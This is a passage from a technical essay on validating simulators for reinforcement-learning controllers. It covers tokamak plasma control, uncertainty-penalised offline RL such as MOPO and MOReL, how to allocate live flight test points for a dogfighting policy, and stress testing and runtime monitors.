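A prediction for a condition nobody has flown needs stronger evidence. Suppose the policy succeeds in 20 approaches at 20,000 feet, and an agency wants to use the simulator in place of flights at 10,000 feet. The successes make it more plausible that the policy will work at 10,000 feet. But to support the simulator's prediction, engineers would need to show that the simulator models the effect of altitude correctly, for example by using it to predict the results at 15,000 feet before flying there.

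Lockheed Martin says it could recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation after the flights. This helps find faults, but matching a flight afterwards is an easier test than predicting it. The project also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's real performance follows its simulated performance. Figures from that software would be much stronger evidence than a count of test points.

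### Which validation work remains

Domain randomization reduces the need for precise values of the parameters it varies. Engineers can accept a drag estimate with a 20% error, or use one policy for several slightly different airframes, if the policy performs well across the whole range. They still have to show that the range contains the real value in the states the policy visits. Drag in a hard turn may be outside the range even when drag measured in level flight is well within it.

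They also have to check that the equations have the right form. One test is to look for a single version of the simulator that reproduces an entire recorded flight to within measurement error. In the stall example, a wide enough range of slopes could include one that matches the lift at 10 degrees and another that matches it at 25, but no single slope could match both. If no version fits the whole flight, something is missing from the family, or a parameter that the simulator holds constant changes during the flight. The test can detect a missing effect only if the flight reaches states where that effect matters, so coverage is still needed.

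Any simulator used to judge the finished policy needs its own validation. Have Remy used high-fidelity simulators to help decide which agents would fly. Randomizing the training simulator doesn't make those later simulators accurate, and an agent could still pass by exploiting their errors.

An agency may also want to use results from the randomized family in place of live tests. A policy might win 55% of its fights in the least favourable version, 85% in the most favourable and 70% on average. If the agency has good evidence that reality lies within the family, it can use 55% as a cautious estimate, subject to sampling error in the simulated fights. The 70% average is a sound forecast only if training sampled each version roughly in proportion to how likely it is, given the evidence, to match reality. Engineers usually choose the ranges to make the policy adaptable, as the OpenAI team did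 with gravity, so they would have to reweight the versions using real measurements.

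## Keeping a policy inside the region where the simulator is trusted

Engineers can also train the policy to avoid states where the simulator is wrong, rather than correct the simulator. They then need validation data only for the remaining states. The best-documented case is a controller for an experimental fusion reactor.

### Controlling a plasma with 19 coils

TCV, at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable. In the most stretched plasma reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), a small vertical displacement would nearly triple in 0.7 milliseconds without correction.

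The policy receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements 10,000 times a second, and each time sets the voltages of all 19 control coils to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target. It trained, usually for one to three days, on 5,000 parallel copies of a physics simulator called FGE, and then ran on the reactor without further adjustment.

FGE calculates how currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect each other. It describes the distribution of pressure and current inside the plasma with two adjustable numbers, rather than calculating how heating changes that distribution. The team used domain randomization for these numbers and for the plasma's electrical resistance, with ranges from earlier experiments.

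The power supplies had a fault that was harder to model. When the current in a coil changes direction and the policy requests too low a voltage, the supply can get stuck at zero output for a long time. The team left this out of the simulator and added a reward term that penalized coil currents near zero. A coil sometimes has to reverse its current, so the policy couldn't avoid zero entirely, but it learned to cross it quickly by requesting a high voltage.

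For other conditions, Degrave and colleagues used terminations. If a coil current exceeds its limit, for example, the simulated run stops and the policy receives a large negative reward. The policy also loses any reward it would have received in the rest of the run. The team called this use of rewards and terminations "learned-region avoidance" and applied it both to states that FGE represents poorly and to the reactor's operating limits.

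Terminations discourage sudden mistakes more than slow ones. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a termination 10 milliseconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full weight, and one 100 milliseconds ahead counts for almost nothing. A policy could therefore drift slowly towards a limit, with little penalty for failing to turn back until it was close.

### Results on the reactor

Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for errors below 5 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 2 centimetres in its shape. The policies met both targets in a range of plasmas:

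| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of shapes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Highly stretched | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Heated, in a shape proposed for the ITER reactor | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| D-shape facing the opposite way | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

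The heated plasma is the most informative about the simulator, because heating changes the distribution that FGE simplifies. The policy's success there suggests that the randomized ranges were wide enough. Coil currents got stuck in an earlier experiment and later crossed zero quickly, which allows a before-and-after comparison. No such comparison exists for the terminations, so it is unclear how much of the success came from keeping the policy out of badly modelled states and how much from FGE's accuracy.

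### A better score in simulation and a worse one on TCV

Members of the same team later tested more precise policies on TCV. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) compares two policies that had to hold a plasma in a fixed shape for one second. A stricter reward cut the shape error in simulation from 0.350 to 0.178 centimetres, but on the reactor the policy trained with that reward had the larger error, 0.863 centimetres against 0.698.

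If that difference is real, the simulator ranked the two policies in the wrong order. However, each policy ran only once, and the method for reconstructing the plasma's shape is typically accurate to about a centimetre. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter policy was less robust to it. The error started low and grew during the run, as one would expect if a small mismatch kept accumulating. A parameter can therefore cause trouble near the edge of the trusted range without leaving it.

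The team also tried a snowflake plasma, which needs two points where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section is zero. The new policy placed these points with an average error of 1.74 centimetres, compared with 3.66 in the earlier experiment. But after 0.58 seconds the vertical oscillations grew and the policy lost the plasma.

The more recent *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to plan safe plasma shutdowns, training a policy to avoid limits that physicists already knew. Its simulator combined simple physics with a model learned from 311 discharges, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter for a future reactor. Training ran many versions of the simulator in parallel to cover its uncertainty, and favoured plans with a high probability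 of avoiding several kinds of instability. In experiments, the plans brought statistically significant improvements in the current and energy remaining when the plasma ended. Five discharges is very little coverage, so the built-in physics and wide safety margins probably contributed much to these results.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

At TCV, people who knew the machine decided what to avoid. When the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings, nobody may know where it is wrong, so some methods estimate this from the data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward $r$ with

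$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the error costs.

Suppose a fighter policy has to choose between two turns. The uncertainties are the one-step errors from the earlier two-region example, and the scores are invented:

| | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Penalised score, λ = 10 | Real score |
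|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate turn | 6 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Hard turn near the stall | 8 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The penalty moves the policy from the hard turn, which actually earns 5.5, to the moderate turn, which earns 6. The switch happens at a penalty weight of about 6.9, so with a weight of 5 the policy would still choose the hard turn.

The theory behind the penalty uses the simulation lemma. Suppose $u$ is never smaller than the simulator's true one-step error, measured as total variation distance, and $\lambda = \gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Write $U(\pi)$ for the discounted total of $u$ over the states a policy visits in the simulator. The simulated score can then be wrong by at most $\lambda U(\pi)$, so the penalised score $V_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi)$ is never higher than the real one. It is also never more than $2\lambda U(\pi)$ below the real one. Training picks the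 policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised score, so for any other policy $\pi$,

$$V_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \ge V_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2\lambda\, U(\pi).$$

The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate, normally including the policy or pilot that produced the recordings.

The weight the theory requires is far too large to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99. Even in ordinary flight, an uncertainty of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost all of the maximum. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ for a different reason, which is that the theory assumes $u$ is never below the true error and their estimate does not guarantee this. They therefore recommend a larger weight if the estimate is below the true error and a smaller one if it is far above it. Without a guaranteed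 $u$, the bound on the real score no longer strictly applies.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. A state-action pair counts as known only if the simulator's error there is guaranteed to be below a threshold. Any unknown pair sends the simulated system to a state called HALT, where it collects a negative reward forever. This is much like a termination at TCV, except that the data determine the boundary.

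The score lost by staying inside the boundary depends on how soon the best policy would cross it. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, scores run from −100 to 100. If the best policy first enters an unknown state after 100 steps, the bound on the loss includes a term of 73 points that greater accuracy within the known region cannot remove. If it first enters one after 500 steps, the term is 1.3 points.

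A penalty restricts the policy less than a boundary does, because the policy can take a few uncertain actions and then return to the trusted region. At TCV, for example, ending the episode when a coil's current reached zero would have prevented the policy from ever reversing that current.

### Evidence that the penalty helps

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a fixed set of recordings, and on 11 it scored higher than the same kind of method without a penalty. They also gave it recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running and had it train a policy to jump while running. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best run in the recordings. The penalty therefore doesn't always confine a policy to the behavior in the recordings.

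The "real" environment in these tests was another simulator. Evidence from hardware comes from the walking robot described earlier. Li and colleagues trained its policies with an adapted version of MOPO that worked only within a narrow range of weights.

### When the uncertainty estimate is too low

In the example of the two turns, suppose the estimate $u$ for the hard turn is 0.10 instead of 0.30. The turn's penalised score rises to 7.0, so the policy chooses it again, and the score that was meant to be cautious is now higher than the real one. A policy can therefore exploit errors in $u$ just as it exploits errors in the simulator. Training makes such cases more likely than chance would, because it favours states where the predicted reward is high and the penalty is too small.

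*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual estimate as the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. Disagreement is a poor estimate when all the models make the same mistake. For example, suppose five models each fit a straight line to lift measurements between 2 and 10 degrees, with slopes from 0.078 to 0.082 per degree. At 25 degrees they nearly agree, predicting lift coefficients between 1.95 and 2.05, but the wing in the earlier example has stalled at that angle and its real coefficient is 0.90. Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but the error estimates from the walking robot's network were also far too low.

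MOPO uses a different estimate, the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts for the next state. This standard deviation includes randomness that no amount of data would remove, so MOPO can penalise a gusty flight condition even when the data cover it thoroughly.

An estimate of error in the dynamics may also leave out the sensors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that controls how fast different parts of a plasma rotate. The policy followed its targets closely in a simulator made of several learned models, but with persistent errors on the real tokamak. The paper identifies the source of the rotation measurements as the main difference between the two settings. Disagreement among models that predict only how the plasma moves would not reveal this difference.

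### Boundaries that exist only in the simulator

A termination condition checks only the simulated state. If a flight simulator underestimates angle of attack by up to 3 degrees, a policy trained to stay below 15 degrees may reach 18 in real flight. Engineers could set the limit at 12, but they would need to know how large the error is, and measuring it requires real flights near the boundary.

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) describes another learned tokamak simulator, which followed a recorded discharge closely for 1,314 steps. A learned controller stayed within tolerance in the simulator, but after it took over on the real machine, the plasma drifted away from its target. Good behaviour in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a policy will stay within the same limits in reality.

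A disturbance can also push the system across the boundary. A policy trained with terminations never learns how to come back, because every training run ends there. The interceptor drone similarly had not learned what to do after a simulated hit. Training the policy to recover would require simulated runs beyond the boundary, where the simulator is wrong. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid a sudden loss of the plasma, and recommend a separate protection system for any tokamak that cannot tolerate one.

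Keeping a policy inside the trusted region is harder against an opponent, because a human pilot who notices which turns the policy avoids can force the fight into those turns. Engineers can include such opponents in training, but the simulator then has to predict correctly which of them would succeed.

### What caution costs

On one of the 12 tests, the penalty cut the score by more than half. The recordings for this test, which used a one-legged hopping robot, included a million steps from an expert policy, and scores were scaled so that an expert gets 100. Simply imitating the recordings scored 112, the method without a penalty scored 56, and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says more generally that in practice MOPO often seems unable to match an expert whose behaviour is in its data.

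Caution can also reduce performance when the region to avoid really is dangerous. In the invented dogfight described earlier, banning hard turns rules out the policy that makes five of them and loses most of its real fights, but it also gives up the 12 percentage points that a single hard turn would add to the steady policy's win rate. To allow exactly one hard turn, engineers would need to know that the real chance of losing control is 10% per turn, which they can only learn by validating the simulator near the stall.

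A program that accepts the ban can validate a much smaller region, which may be a sensible trade when flights are scarce. The evidence holds only while the ban is in place. If somebody later relaxes the ban to win more fights, the retrained policy will enter states that the program chose not to validate.

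## Choosing live test points from the states a policy reaches

A program still has to compare its simulator with real flights, even if it corrects the simulator, randomizes it or keeps the policy out of the worst regions. It can usually fly only a few dozen live test points, each with its own starting geometry, speed and manoeuvre. Simulated flights of the finished policy are a good guide to choosing these points, but errors in the simulator can make them misleading.

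### From simulated fights to a list of tests

Suppose engineers run a finished dogfighting policy in 2,000 simulated one-minute fights. They vary the starting positions, the opponent, the sensor noise and any simulator settings they are unsure of, and log every state and command. The number of fights limits how rare a manoeuvre they can expect to see. A manoeuvre that occurs, on average, in one fight in 1,000 has a 14% chance of never appearing in the log.

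The log contains 6 million time steps, so engineers have to group them. They can cut the fights into one-second stretches, describe each by a few numbers, such as speed, altitude, angle of attack, the opponent's position and the peak pitch rate, and use a clustering program to group similar stretches. The description should include the commands as well as the state. If one stretch starts at 300 knots and 15 degrees angle of attack with a steady pull, and another starts at the same values with rapid stick reversals, the simulator may be accurate for only one of them. Each group should be narrow enough for the simulator's error to be similar throughout, but wide enough for a test pilot to reach.

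Engineers then rank the groups by how often the policy visits them, how much an error there would matter, and how much they doubt the simulator there. The log gives the frequency. To estimate the consequence, they can shift the simulated aircraft's state by a plausible error, rerun the rest of the fight and see how much the win rate changes. The coverage measures described earlier give some idea of the doubt. Here are three invented groups:

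| Group | Share of flight time | Effect of a plausible error | Distance to nearest validation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pursuit | 60% | Win rate falls by 1 point | 0.4 |
| Hard turns near the stall | 40% | Win rate falls by 15 points | 3.1 |
| Low pull-outs from a dive | 0.5% | Aircraft may hit the ground | 2.6 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Hard turns should clearly get the most tests. Whether low pull-outs should get more than ordinary pursuit is a matter of judgement, and multiplying the columns together would hide that judgement.

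There is some evidence that simulation can identify useful live tests. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to select track tests for a real self-driving car and found this effective. However, they generated their tests from formal descriptions of scenarios and safety properties, not by grouping the states a policy had visited.

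The Department of Defense's simulation manual requires a list of specific test points with a mathematical justification. For programs under the testing Director's oversight, the final validation plan is due at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. If engineers retrain the policy in those 30 days, the list may no longer match the states the policy visits. They could instead specify the selection procedure and the number of points in the plan, then add the points once the policy is final, but it's unclear from the manual whether reviewers would accept that.

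### Replaying commands, flying the policy and probing beyond it

Engineers can test the simulator's dynamics with the replay described earlier, in which a pilot flies the aircraft to a chosen state and a computer sends the commands that the policy issued from that state in simulation. If the pilot aims for 300 knots and an angle of attack of 15 degrees but reaches 306 knots and 14 degrees, engineers rerun the simulator from the state the pilot reached, using the same commands, so that the pilot's miss doesn't count as simulator error. A replay is relatively easy to approve because testers know every command in advance.

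Replays should be short, perhaps a second or two, because after that the real aircraft may be in a state where the policy would have issued different commands.

Flying the policy on the real aircraft shows which states it reaches with real sensors and delays. Engineers can also restart the simulator from each recorded state and compare its prediction for the next step with what the aircraft did. A one-minute flight at 50 steps a second gives 3,000 comparisons, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical. But testers lose control over the conditions, as in any closed-loop test.

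Probes test states just outside the policy's usual ones, for example 20 knots slower or 2 degrees higher in angle of attack than 99% of its visits. A gust, an unfamiliar opponent or the next round of training could take the policy there. Probes also show how quickly the simulator's error grows outside the usual states. If the error is 0.05 at 18 degrees, 0.06 at 20 and 0.25 at 22, a policy that usually stays below 20 degrees has very little margin.

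### Dividing 40 test points

Leave the low pull-outs aside for now, and suppose engineers want to estimate the simulator's average error over the policy's visits. The error varies from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in ordinary pursuit and 0.20 near the stall. With $n_A$ independent points in ordinary pursuit and $n_B$ near the stall, the standard error of the estimate is

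$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2 \times 0.05^2}{n_A} + \frac{0.4^2 \times 0.20^2}{n_B}}.$$

| Points in ordinary pursuit | Points near the stall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 0.080 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.021 |
| 11 | 29 | 0.017 |

The split of 39 and 1 has about the same mix as the validation data in the earlier two-region example. Nearly all its uncertainty comes from the single point near the stall. Engineers would need about 850 points in that mix to match the precision of the split of 11 and 29.

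Splitting the 40 points in proportion to the policy's visits, 24 to the first group and 16 to the second, gives most of the improvement. The best split, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's number of points proportional to its share of visits multiplied by its spread. Here the products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, which gives 11 and 29 points.

Nobody knows the spreads before the first flight, so engineers can fly five points in each group, estimate the spreads, and use the estimates to divide the other 30. A standard deviation based on five points is typically off by about a third, but such errors add little to the standard error of the result. Even if the spread near the stall were really only 0.05, the split of 11 and 29 would give a standard error of 0.010, compared with 0.008 for 24 and 16.

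A wrong visit share can cause a larger error. The 40% comes from simulation, and the real aircraft might spend only 20% of its time near the stall. With the average errors from the two-region example, 0.01 and 0.30, engineers would then report 0.126 when the correct figure is 0.068. The difference of 0.058 is more than three times the standard error, and testing more points in the same groups would not reduce it. The manual requires validation reports to estimate this kind of systematic uncertainty separately from statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples.

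### A quota for rare, severe states

The allocation rule would give the low pull-outs no tests, because their share of 0.5% and spread of 0.20 work out to about a third of one point out of 40. Picking 40 points at random from the policy's visits would hardly be better, because there is an 82% chance that none would be a low pull-out.

Engineers who only want the average error can ignore the pull-outs, but an agency also needs to know whether the policy will fly into the ground. One option is to multiply each group's share by a weight for severity, but the result then depends almost entirely on the weight. The pull-outs get 3 points with a weight of 10 and 19 with a weight of 100. Setting aside a fixed number of points is simpler and easier to defend. If six go to the pull-outs, the other 34 still give a standard error of 0.019 for the common groups, up from 0.017.

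Six test points are enough to reveal a gross error. If the simulator is badly wrong in half of all pull-outs, the chance that six independent tests all miss it is under 2%. But six successes would still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 39% on the failure rate, so they can't show that failures are rare. Testers can fly the pull-outs at 15,000 feet, using an imaginary ground level, provided they correct for the thinner air.

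### Training a policy to find the simulator's errors

These test points all come from the visits of one trained policy. Dann and colleagues propose training another policy that earns its reward wherever the simulator is wrong. At each step the reward is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states,

$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a) = W_1\big(P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

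If the errors in the two-region example are distances of this kind and the discount factor is 0.99, the dogfight policy would collect a total of 12.6. A policy that spent all its time near the stall would collect 30.

The justification extends the simulation lemma. The effect of each wrong transition on the policy's score is at most $L_v$ times the distance, where $L_v$ limits how steeply the expected score changes between neighbouring states. Adding up over a whole flight and taking the worst policy gives

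$$\max_\pi \left| V_{\text{real}}(\pi) - V_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \right| \le \gamma L_v \, \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{\text{err}}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over real flights. Finding the maximum on the right is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In practice, a neural network called a critic estimates the errors, the method collects data where they are large, and the simulator trains on the new data. Then the cycle repeats.

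The inequality guarantees that if no policy can accumulate much error, the simulator's scores are reliable for every policy. But a policy that accumulates a lot of error may still get the right score, because $L_v$ treats every error as if it had the worst possible effect. The search can therefore use test flights on errors that make no difference to a fight.

The guarantees also need strong assumptions. One theorem bounds the gap that remains after a finite number of rounds, but it assumes that the collected data already cover the states that any policy of interest would visit, which is what the search is supposed to achieve. In another, the repeated cycle settles into a balance between the simulator and the data collection if both improve by no-regret methods. That balance can still include large errors. For example, a simulator whose equations leave out stall will remain wrong near stall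 however much data the search collects there.

Dann and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple navigation task. An agent has to cross a plane from left to right through a small gap in a wall. A strong wind in front of the gap and inside it pushes the agent downwards. The first round of data came from random moves that started all over the plane, so it contained little about the gap. The critic correctly marked the wall and the windy passage as the places with the largest errors. Later rounds concentrated on them, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

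On the five control tasks mentioned earlier, the initial data contained too few examples of sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits.

| Task | Sensitive-region error, standard training | Sensitive-region error, error-seeking | Reduction there | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20× | 0.72× (worse) |
| Reaching arm | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55× | 1.35× |
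| One-legged hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86× | 1.47× |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86× | 1.53× |
| Two-legged runner | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74× | 1.73× |

The reductions of about 1.5 to 2.2 times are consistent, but the comparison favours the error-seeking method, which kept adding new samples while the standard simulators trained only on the initial data. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any extra data in those regions. For the two-legged runner, the error fell by the same factor everywhere, so there is no sign that the targeting itself helped. The tests also let the method sample any state directly, which is impossible with a real aircraft.

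A second experiment is fairer, because both methods collected a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a simulator. The baseline gathered its data with a policy trained to score well at the task. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely in the learned simulators. With error-seeking data, these policies came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, while the baseline failed on three. The two methods also fitted their simulators differently, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

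At 50 steps a second, a million steps takes about five and a half hours of flying. That is possible, but deliberately sending an aircraft wherever its simulator is least accurate would be dangerous. Engineers could instead run the search against a more detailed simulator and fly only a few of the states it finds, though the search would miss errors that both simulators share. They could also restrict the search to policies that behave much like the one they intend to use.

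Emphasizing hard cases too much can increase error. On the hopper, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 when Dann and colleagues capped the weight of hard samples at 3, but 0.119 when they capped it at 10.

### Exploration policies learned in simulation

Wagenmaker and colleagues also separate collecting data from performing the task, but they train their data-collecting policies in the simulator. They argue that exploring is often easier to learn than solving a task because it requires less precision. For example, if the simulated friction is wrong, a policy that has to push a puck to the edge of a table may fail, but one that only knocks the puck around still produces data about the real friction.

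Their proof uses a task like a combination lock. Each step offers two actions, and only an unbroken run of the first action leads to the state where the simulator and reality differ. Over 20 steps, random actions reach that state about once in 500,000 attempts. The best policy in the simulator always takes the second action, so it never reaches it. An exploration policy trained in the simulator to reach every state gets there easily, because the simulator is correct up to that point.

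In general, their method needs a number of real attempts that grows only as a power of the task's length, where the simpler methods can need exponentially many. But this requires the simulator's one-step error to be no larger than

$$\frac{\lambda}{64\, d\, H A^3}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics, $H$ the number of steps and $A$ the number of actions. The value of $\lambda$ measures how well policies can reach the least accessible feature and cannot exceed $1/d$. With 10 features, 3 actions and 50 steps, the error must be below about 1 in 9 million even at the largest possible $\lambda$, which hardly any simulator of a real machine could achieve.

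The experiments are more encouraging. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies to push a puck with a simulated robot arm, rewarding each policy both for progress on the task and for behaving recognisably differently from the others. On the real arm, data from these policies led to a successful pushing policy in all six runs. Further training the best simulated policy on its own real attempts failed in all six of its runs, although its original training had included domain randomization. If the two methods were equally good, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 460 experiments.

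The team wanted data for training a policy, but engineers could use the same idea for validation. They could train several policies to reach different kinds of slow turn, whether or not those turns win fights, and use the policies' flights to measure the simulator's error near the stall.

### Searching for likely failures

Engineers also need to find the circumstances that produce rare, severe states. Adaptive stress testing leaves the policy unchanged and trains a program to choose disturbances, such as gusts or another aircraft's movements, that make the policy fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision.

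The program looks for the most likely failure, because almost any system fails under strange enough conditions. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. The program therefore loses reward for unlikely disturbances. If a run ends without a failure, it also loses reward in proportion to the miss distance, which steers the search towards near misses (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020).

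Suppose one strong gust would cause a crash, and so would three milder gusts in a row. The strong gust has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each milder gust has a probability of 1 in 10. If the milder gusts are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000. The search should prefer the three-gust sequence, because the policy is ten times as likely to encounter it and testers therefore learn more from it.

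The method doesn't require the simulator's equations. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator needs to return only the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Lee and colleagues' version can also work when the simulator's state is hidden, by controlling its random number generator.

They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the system it was replacing did not. Engineers could adapt this to validation by running one policy in two simulators and searching for likely disturbances that cause a crash in only one. At least one of the simulators must then be wrong. Testers can't safely reproduce the crash in a real aircraft, but they can fly the harmless seconds before it and see which simulator predicts them better.

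A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the policy safe, and the probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. Any failures a search does find occur in the simulator, so some may be impossible in reality.

### States that the simulator never shows

The most serious objection to choosing tests this way is that engineers may be relying on the simulator they are supposed to check. In the earlier example of a simulator with too much thrust, the simulated aircraft might hold a tight turn at 350 knots while the real one slows to 220. However many simulated fights engineers run, none will contain a tight turn at 220 knots, so no group will contain one and all 40 test points may miss it.

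Flying the policy would reveal this error in the first tight turn. Engineers should therefore spend part of the budget on such flights before they allocate the rest. They can measure how far the real states lie from the simulated ones and create new groups for any that are far away. If one real fight in ten contains a state that never occurs in simulation, ten fights have a 65% chance of including it. If only one in 100 does, the chance is about 10%.

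Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, to estimate roughly how likely the next real flight is to be of a new kind. They classify each flight by its most extreme manoeuvre, then divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of flights. If there are three such kinds after 20 flights, the chance is about 3/20, or 15%. The estimate assumes that every flight's conditions come from the same distribution, so engineers can't apply it to flights they chose because they expected surprises.

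It also helps to test outside the policy's usual states and at a few evenly spaced points chosen without the simulator. Engineers can also run the policy in simulators with different equations, since one of them may predict the loss of speed. As a further precaution, the real system in Wagenmaker and colleagues' theoretical method follows an exploration policy up to some step and then takes random actions. They prove that if the simulator's error meets their condition, the exploration policy gets close enough to the important real states for a short run of random actions to reach them. Random commands are reasonable for a robot arm pushing a puck, but in a fighter near the stall they would have to be small and brief.

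These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Wagenmaker and colleagues' counterexample, described earlier, shows that a policy can cover everything the simulator represents and still miss the data that matter. But the loss they prove there is only as large as the simulator's one-step error, so a wrong choice of tests need not be disastrous when the simulator is nearly right.

### Range safety and stopping rules

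The ranking favours states near the stall or the ground, where testers are most likely to lose an aircraft. For live tests of autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a separate, predictable program monitors the policy and can take control to bring the aircraft to a safe state. This lets testers explore more aggressively. However, defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, according to the guidebook.

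The monitor must not depend on the model that the flight is meant to test. A fighter in a 30-degree dive at 600 feet per second needs about 370 feet of altitude to level off at 5 g, but about 490 feet at 4 g. If the monitor is set for 5 g and the wing can deliver only 4 g, it will start the recovery about 120 feet too late. Engineers should base the monitor's limits on measured performance and add a margin.

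Takeovers also limit the data. If the monitor takes over at an angle of attack of 20 degrees whenever the policy heads for 25, the flights provide no data above 20. Dropping those flights from the analysis would make the simulator look better than it is. Engineers should record each takeover and the policy's command at the time, and run the simulator with the same monitor switched on. If the operational aircraft will fly without the monitor, engineers will need other evidence for the states that the monitor kept the test aircraft from reaching.

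Testers can work up to the dangerous points, starting with one-second replays at high altitude. Before each flight, engineers write down the simulator's prediction and the largest error they will accept. If they predict a turn rate of 14 degrees per second, accept an error of 1, and measure 11, they should find the cause before anyone flies a harder turn. If they then refit the simulator, they need new test points to validate it.

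A safety officer should be free to stop testing at any time, but stopping because the results look good or bad biases the conclusion. If engineers test for a difference between simulator and reality after every 8 of the 40 points, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of the five checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. They can keep it below 5% by lowering the rate to 1% per check.

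It is less risky to stop once the estimate is precise enough, because that decision depends mainly on the spread of the errors. With the best split, reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes about 31 points, which leaves nine for pull-outs and surprises. If engineers retrain the policy partway through, they should repeat the simulated fights and the grouping before the next flight.
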